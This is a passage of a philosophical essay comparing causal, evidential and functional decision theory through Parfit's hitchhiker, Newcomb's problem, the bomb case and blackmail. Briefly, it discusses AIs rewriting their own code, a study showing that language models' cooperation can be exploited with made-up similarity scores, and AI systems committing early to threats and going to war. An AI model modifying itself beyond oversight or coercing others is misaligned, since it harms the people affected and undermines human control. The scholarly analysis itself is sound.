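The AI's designers also choose its disposition, so they don't face the traveller's difficulty of changing a character he already has. In his post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a string of data recording all its memories and observations, and having to choose what to output.

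An AI might also change itself after its designers have finished. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski gives two reasons to study this possibility: powerful systems may gain access to their own code or neural weights, and it is prudent to consider self-modification even if we think we have ruled it out.

### The limit of self-modification

Even if a CDT agent can repair itself, there is still reason to design something better, because the repair is incomplete. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following CDT would stop using it in future problems of this kind but continue using it in those already under way.

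Suppose an AI using CDT can rewrite itself at noon and may face either of two Newcomb predictors. One read its code at 11 a.m., and the other will read it at 1 p.m. By becoming a one-boxer at noon, the AI can cause the later predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. It can't affect what the earlier predictor did, so one-boxing there would only cost it $1,000. CDT therefore recommends new code that takes one box if the prediction came after noon and two boxes if it came before. If the 11 a.m. predictor was good enough to foresee the rewriting, she also foresaw this exception and left box B empty.

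The same thing can happen in the hitchhiker case. If the driver examines the AI on the spot, the AI can first rewrite itself to become an agent that pays, and so get its ride. But a rescue company might instead have decided whether to send a car by studying last week's copy of the AI. According to CDT, the AI then has no reason to become an agent that pays this company, and if the company predicted this, it won't send a car.

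Even unmodified, CDT might recommend one-boxing if the predictor works by simulation. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that near-perfect prediction of a human being would require simulating their thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a person choosing between the boxes cannot tell whether he is the original or the simulation. If he is the simulation, his choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty. Neal thinks CDT then recommends one-boxing, but that two-boxing is correct when the predictor relies only on statistical patterns, as a present-day predictor would have to. His argument might carry over to an AI in town that suspects it is a copy the driver is running, if the copy cares what happens to the original.

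### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's first replacement for CDT was timeless decision theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* argues that, on many problems, agents using CDT or EDT would choose to imitate an agent using his theory if they could. Functional decision theory (FDT), which he and Soares presented in 2017, developed from timeless decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a formula that all three theories share. The expected utility of an act *a* is

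EU(*a*) = Σⱼ P(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ; *x*) × U(*o*ⱼ)

Here *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, U(*o*ⱼ) is how much the agent values each one, and *x* is everything the agent has observed. P(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ; *x*) is the probability that outcome *o*ⱼ would come about if the agent did *a* after observing *x*. The agent multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. The theories disagree only about the arrow, that is, about what to imagine when one thinks "if I do *a*":

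- EDT: Suppose you learned that you had done *a*. How likely would each outcome then be?
- CDT: Change your physical act to *a*, along with whatever the act causes, and keep everything else as it is.
- FDT: Change the output of your decision procedure to *a*, along with whatever depends on that output, and keep everything else as it is.

A choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill shows how the first two can differ. If you learned that a sensible person had taken the $1, you might infer that someone nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if you took the $1 yourself in an ordinary situation, you would be $99 poorer than if you had taken the $100.

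FDT's reading relies on *subjunctive dependence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems subjunctively depends on a function when both systems are computing it. Suppose two calculators are both working out 6,288 + 1,048. They may have different designs, and neither affects the other, but if one displays 7,336, you can be nearly sure that the other does too, because both are computing the same function. It would be a mistake to imagine the first calculator correctly giving a different answer while the second still gave 7,336. But if both calculators happen to be pink, you can easily imagine one being green without changing the other.

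A good predictor is like the second calculator. She has an accurate model of your decision procedure, so when you imagine the procedure giving a different answer, you should also imagine her predicting a different answer. No signal travels back in time. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent compares these two expected values:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

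The agent takes one box. Whatever probability a CDT agent assigns to box B being full, it uses that same probability for both options, so it always finds two-boxing better by $1,000.

EDT also recommends one-boxing here, but FDT does not treat every correlation as a reason to act. In one example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT, in its simplest form, recommends that people who would enjoy smoking abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion isn't computing or predicting its decision.

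FDT requires a specification of which things depend on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working this out from observation, and they describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

### Seeing the money first

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, you choose without knowing what is in box B, but the traveller in town already knows that he got his ride. The *transparent* Newcomb problem, which the computer scientist Gary Drescher described, is a closer match. Both boxes are transparent, and you see that both are full. The predictor filled box B if and only if she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind when you saw that both boxes were full.

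CDT and EDT now agree that you should take both boxes, since you can see the million and nothing you learn about your choice will make it disappear. FDT still recommends taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this choice "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. In their version of the desert case, the fare is $1,000 and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The payoffs do match exactly:

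| What happens | Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| You get the benefit and give up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You get the benefit and keep the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| You don't get the benefit | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Every figure in the last column is $1,001,000 higher than the one beside it, and adding the same amount to every outcome does not affect the choice. (The last row assumes that you take the $1,000 when box B is empty.) The equivalence also requires the driver to predict an act. The paper first describes her as a lie detector, which is closer to Barnes's judge of present intentions, but judging the traveller's intentions is equivalent to predicting his act if he already knows what he will do in town.

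Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these people may be picturing death in one case and a pile of money in the other, or may feel that refusing to pay would betray someone who saved their life. Gauthier was more consistent. According to Barnes, he held that one-boxing is rational even when both boxes are transparent.

An FDT agent takes into account that it is in town. It considers what its procedure should output when it observes the town, which is the output the driver was predicting. If that output were "refuse", the agent would probably never have reached town. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a *policy*, a plan that assigns an act to each situation it might observe.

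### The numbers

Suppose that the driver is right 99% of the time, both about people who will pay and about people who won't. A traveller whose policy is to pay has a 99% chance of losing the $1,000 fare and a 1% chance that the driver misjudges him and leaves him to die. A traveller whose policy is to refuse has a 99% chance of being left and a 1% chance of a free ride. Their expected losses are:

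- Paying policy: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Refusing policy: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Paying would still be the better policy if the driver were much worse at predicting what the hitchhiker will do. If her accuracy is *p*, the paying policy has an expected loss of 1,000*p* + 1,000,000(1 − *p*) dollars and the refusing policy has an expected loss of 1,000,000*p*. Paying is better when *p* is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. If the driver tossed a coin, refusing would be slightly better, with an expected loss of $500,000 against $500,500, but paying is better if she predicts even slightly more accurately than that. The threshold is so low because the fare is tiny compared with the benefit. In the earlier example, where the reward was 40% of what the ride was worth, the threshold was 62.5%.

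The calculation changes once the traveller is safely in town, because the driver's accuracy no longer matters. Paying loses the traveller $1,000 and refusing loses nothing. Nobody in this debate disputes either calculation. Parfit would use the earlier one to decide what sort of person to be and the one in town to decide what to do, whereas a follower of FDT uses the earlier one for both.

### Two experiments from 2026

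In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates policies and tested it on a small version of Newcomb's problem. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards and usually assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not its policy. Infra-Bayesianism drops this assumption and also lets an agent prepare for the worst case when it has no grounds for assigning probabilities.

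In their test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor had predicted one-boxing. The predictor read the agent's policy. The researchers varied the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 100% and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed below that. This is the best policy, since at accuracy *p* one-boxing earns 10*p* dollars on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10*p*.

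The agent did not discover this by experience. The researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. The result confirms that their program calculates correctly when it is given how the predictor's behaviour depends on its policy. Supplying that information is the unsolved part of FDT. Because the box was opaque, the agent also never had to give up money after seeing its reward.

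In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied language models, which nobody had designed to follow a particular decision theory. They were interested in the fact that two AI agents facing each other may run on the same model, a situation with little parallel among people. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an extreme case, in which you play a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as you do. A CDT agent defects because its choice has no effect on the twin, while an FDT agent cooperates because the same reasoning will produce both choices.

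Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, sampling each decision ten times, and told them how similar the other player was on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, though it cooperated somewhat more as similarity increased.

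In their written reasoning, the models that cooperated usually cited their own payoff and seldom the total for both players, so they were mostly not being generous. As similarity rose, they argued more often that similar reasoners would make the same choice. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were only random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Anyone could exploit an agent that cooperates for such reasons by giving it a made-up score.

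The experiment also cannot distinguish EDT from FDT, since both recommend cooperating with a close enough copy. Kundu and colleagues mostly describe the models' reasoning in terms of EDT, and they cite an evaluation by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which more capable models tended to favour EDT more. The desert case would distinguish the two theories, because an EDT agent that can see it has reached town keeps its money.

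## Must the correct theory recommend its own use?

An agent that follows FDT pays the driver once it is in town, while agents that follow CDT or EDT keep their money. Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments that FDT is right about this. Their arguments address the transparent Newcomb problem, but they apply equally to the desert case.

### Three arguments for FDT

The argument from precommitment starts from a premise both sides accept, that CDT or EDT agents would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 behind if they knew in advance that they would face the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to predictably behave as though one had precommitted. The agent then gets the same results without the trouble of finding something to bind it.

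The argument from the value of information is an objection to EDT. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. But an EDT agent takes one box when it cannot see into box B and both boxes when it sees that both are full, and the predictor knows this. On the figures given earlier, the agent can expect $990,000 if box B is opaque and $11,000 if it is transparent, so it would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, which an FDT agent would not need.

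The argument from utility is that FDT agents get more utility. A good predictor will nearly always fill box B for them and leave it empty for followers of CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone, whatever their decision theory, should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. If some other theory were correct, parents would have reason to hide decision theory textbooks from their children. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the other two arguments get their force from this one. If binding or blindfolding oneself were important for getting more utility, they would probably recommend it.

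### A theory that advises its own replacement

Yudkowsky and Soares also turn the first argument into a general requirement: we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. CDT does not, because a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors will rewrite itself to use a different decision procedure. They report that two defenders of CDT, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence and hold that this inconsistency over time is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of rational action endorses.

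Parfit's view supports Burgess and Joyce. He held that a self-effacing theory may still be true. In one of his examples, Satan makes sure that anyone who believes the best theory does badly by that theory's standard, so no correct theory could recommend itself. Satan could do the same to people who believe FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems". Roughly, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Satan's problem is unfair because he punishes people for what they believe. The problem with the driver is fair, since she will take anyone who is going to pay, whatever their reasons.

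The requirement is more plausible with this restriction, but it still needs an argument. A defender of CDT can say that the driver rewards people who are disposed to act irrationally, and that it is sensible to become such a person to collect the reward. Parfit says this about the traveller, and defining "rational" to include only self-endorsing procedures does not show that he was wrong.

### Is this Gauthier's inference again?

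Gauthier argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit rejected this, and the argument from precommitment looks very similar. The man who drinks the drug during the robbery has rationally committed himself to behaving wildly, but this does not make it rational to beat his children. Binding oneself also differs from acting as though one were bound. A traveller who has handed over his watch does best to pay, because he wants the watch back, but one who has handed over nothing would do better for himself by walking away. Defenders of the argument have to explain why he should pay anyway.

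The remark about the daughter is even less convincing. If Parfit's demon rewarded people for holding the belief about Bertie and the pink bow tie, it would also be good news to hear that she held it.

Defenders of FDT can reply that the theory does not infer a belief's truth from its usefulness, as Parfit's principle G2 did. FDT evaluates the decision itself, by comparing what follows if the traveller's procedure outputs "pay" with what follows if it outputs "refuse".

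This seems a good answer to the charge that FDT rests on a fallacy, but it makes the arguments for FDT less persuasive. The answer assumes that a man standing in town should evaluate refusing to pay by imagining that the driver left him in the desert. Parfit would say that the man should imagine going home with his money. Unless we already accept FDT's account of what depends on a decision, the arguments from precommitment and utility seem to require the inference that Parfit rejected.

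### The bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which following FDT is fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict which box you would take, and she put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

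MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw. As a commenter pointed out, if it saw an empty box, FDT has no quarrel with taking Right when you see a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor predict what you would do on seeing the bomb. We can then compare two policies:

- Take Right on seeing the bomb: you almost certainly lose $100.
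- Take Left on seeing the bomb: you almost certainly lose nothing, but there is a 1 in 10²⁴ chance that the predictor gets you wrong and you burn to death.

If burning to death is as bad as losing *L* dollars, the second policy has an expected loss of *L*/10²⁴ dollars, so it is the better policy unless *L* is more than 10²⁶. Even if you counted your death as a loss of a trillion dollars, the expected loss would be only a trillionth of a dollar. FDT therefore recommends taking Left, even though you can see the bomb and know that you will die.

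MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on decision theories, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option will lead to, you should choose the best one. But paying the driver violates it too, since once he is in town, the traveller is certain that paying will leave him $1,000 poorer. Anyone who accepts the principle has to agree with Parfit that paying is irrational.

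*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that people who would take Left virtually never find a bomb there, and it quotes a comparison with passengers whose plane happened to crash. Demski, replying to MacAskill, argued that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. MacAskill had objected that this standard gives silly advice, such as choosing an avocado sandwich over a hummus one because you once expected to prefer it, even though you have now tried both and prefer hummus. Demski answered that the standard does not imply this, because even by your earlier probabilities, the best policy was to eat whichever you turned out to prefer.

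Demski is right about the sandwiches. The comparison with the plane is less helpful, because the passengers had to decide before they knew what would happen. If one of them learned just before take-off that this plane was going to crash, he should get off, even though flying is usually safe.

The case closely resembles the end of Parfit's coconut story. In both, a man has a disposition that nearly always serves him well, but someone makes a rare mistake about him, and he will die for nothing if he acts on the disposition. Parfit's reasons for calling the refusal irrational also apply to taking Left. However, FDT may not recommend refusing to give up the coconut. The master makes the threat only because he has forgotten what the other man is like, so this threat does not depend on the man's policy. If the man can see that the master has forgotten, his best policy is to ignore threats except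 when the master has really forgotten, unless the master could gain by making himself forget. Bomb allows no such exception, because the predictor was predicting what the man would do in exactly this situation.

Gauthier's revised test gives a more believable answer. It requires that you still expect to be better off than if you had never made the commitment. The traveller passes, but the man who takes Left fails, because without the commitment he would have lost only $100. On this view he takes Right, and since the predictor can foresee that, the man has to pay the $100. Losing $100 seems a minor drawback compared with accepting FDT's conclusion that he should take Left.

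### Schwarz's referee report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Suppose a blackmailer has threatened to ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Functional decision theory implies that you should refuse, because she seldom threatens people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this "insane", since she has already threatened you and you cannot change that. But he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

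In a similar example from Yudkowsky and Soares, whether an FDT agent pays depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. She demands $1,000 and will otherwise release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the agents who would refuse, a policy of refusing has an expected loss of $900, while paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when it is holding her letter and knows that she has made a mistake. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. If she demanded $1 and threatened the same damage, it would refuse only if her error rate were below one in a million.

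Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems bad for the people who follow it. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. Schwarz says that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents. A defender might answer that more FDT agents get to exist, but this does not help a man who already exists and could decide not to have children.

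Schwarz also thinks we don't need FDT to build agents that resist blackmail. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather suffer the damage than give in, so blackmailers would have no reason to threaten it.

### How one algorithm bears on another

In FDT, a decision procedure is a mathematical function. If it outputs "pay" in a situation, it could not have output "refuse" there, any more than 6,288 + 1,048 could have been 7,000. To compare its options, an FDT agent must therefore suppose that the function gives an output it cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they think the difficulty is technical. They say that mathematicians manage to reason about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

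Schwarz is less hopeful. Mathematicians who prove something by contradiction accept whatever follows from the false supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. By this standard, if FDT had a different output in Newcomb's problem, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who refuses, which is an ordinary possibility.

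In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Adelstein (2026) argues that the problem leaves FDT with almost no content. To apply FDT to two similar but different systems, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, we need to know whether the second would have given a different output if the first had. We could judge this by how well their outputs correlate, but an agent that may treat its own output as evidence about everything else will refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion case, the mistake FDT was supposed to avoid. Letting the agent treat its output as evidence only about other algorithms does not help. Adelstein imagines an algorithm that checks whether people have the lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. An agent's choice not to smoke would then be evidence that the algorithm had not damaged its health.

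Levinstein and Soares had already conceded in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that a full statement of FDT needs an account of logically impossible suppositions and of similarity between algorithms. MacAskill adds that most predictors would not run anything like your algorithm. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, someone could predict your choice from your nationality, and FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes.

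Adelstein also posted his essay on LessWrong, where several people defended FDT. One commenter proposed that the agent assume it gives a certain output and work out what follows. Suppose an agent in a red room is playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy in a blue room, and the copy's program is written in a slightly different notation. The agent can prove that neither the room's color nor the notation affects the choice, so if it cooperates, the copy does too. Another commenter argued that theories of causation have similar gaps. Philosophers who explain causation by the closest possible world in which you act differently also have trouble saying which world that is. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026), by a published decision theorist, accepts that FDT may be under-defined but holds that we can construct well-defined variants that do what FDT was meant to do.

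The proof method seems to work for copies and translations, and Adelstein himself makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match. That would cover some important AI cases, but an agent can't use the method to decide what to assume about a system that is merely similar. The comparison with causation is partly fair, but we can often discover causes by experiment, and nobody has a comparable method for FDT.

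The driver in the desert need not raise the same problem, even though she sees only a blush and is not running the traveller's decision procedure. The traveller blushes because he knows what he will do in town. If he knows himself well, the accurate model of his decision is in his own head, and the driver only has to read his face.

### What "does best" means

MacAskill objects that the claim that FDT "gets the most utility" is ambiguous, because it could be about acts or about procedures for choosing them. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent, but to play well he needs rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are standards for assessing acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents do better, they are usually assessing the procedure, and which procedure is best depends on what the world is like. FDT would be a bad procedure to follow, for example,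 in a world where people burned its followers at the stake.

MacAskill prefers to apply CDT separately to acts and to everything else we might evaluate, such as characters and rules. On this view, the traveller is right to become someone who pays but wrong to pay. MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational, but his view is otherwise very close to Parfit's.

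*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* offers FDT's supporters a similar way to describe their view, on which we commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to precommit to. According to the paper, this leads to the same choices as FDT, including in the bomb case, but we don't have to call those choices rational. On this description, the dispute with Parfit over the traveller largely disappears.

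Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population, partly because blackmailers leave them alone. But he thinks it is fairer to put both kinds of agent in the same situations, however those situations arose, and then the selfish CDT agents generally do better. Restricting the comparison to fair problems does not settle the matter. Defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

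The best disposition also depends on how other agents behave. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents that choose only by expected consequences bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has an advantage. For example, if two drivers are heading towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, a driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore has reason to commit early, before it has thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is, and that end up at war when they meet years later.

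A commenter on the post quoted Parfit's discussion of threat-fulfillers, who have the same advantage over people who give in to threats. They lose that advantage among threat-ignorers, and if two threat-fulfillers meet, they may destroy each other.

FDT does not remove the incentive to commit first. An FDT agent refuses to pay the blackmailer because her decision to threaten it depends on how she predicts it will respond. If she has already committed to threatening everyone, refusing will not prevent the threat, so FDT recommends paying. She may therefore gain by committing before she considers the agent's policy, and the agent may gain by committing to refuse even a blackmailer who has done so. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* argues that decision theory has no sharp boundary with game theory whenever predictors consider what an agent would do in situations that may never arise.

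Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a measure of a decision theory's performance. The measure, E(U(*d*)), is the average utility people would have if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow theory *d*, perhaps through education. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if people's beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. Under the same conditions, a theory that tells each person to maximise his own utility, instead of going by the population average, does at least as well as any other.

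Newcomb's problem violates the second condition, because a person's decision theory may also affect the prediction. Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if people follow CDT instead of EDT. Followers of CDT always gain *x*, but their chance of getting *z* is lower by Δ. CDT therefore does better when Δ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.1% with the usual sums. Sjölander does not discuss FDT's score, but on his assumptions any theory that always recommends one-boxing does as well as EDT.

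If the predictor relies on people's age, sex and education, teaching them a different theory will not change her predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT does better. Δ would also be zero for the rescue company that studied last week's copy of an AI. If the predictor relies on people's body language or brain activity, Δ may be large. Parfit could accept these results as advice about what to teach people, but not as evidence about which acts are rational.
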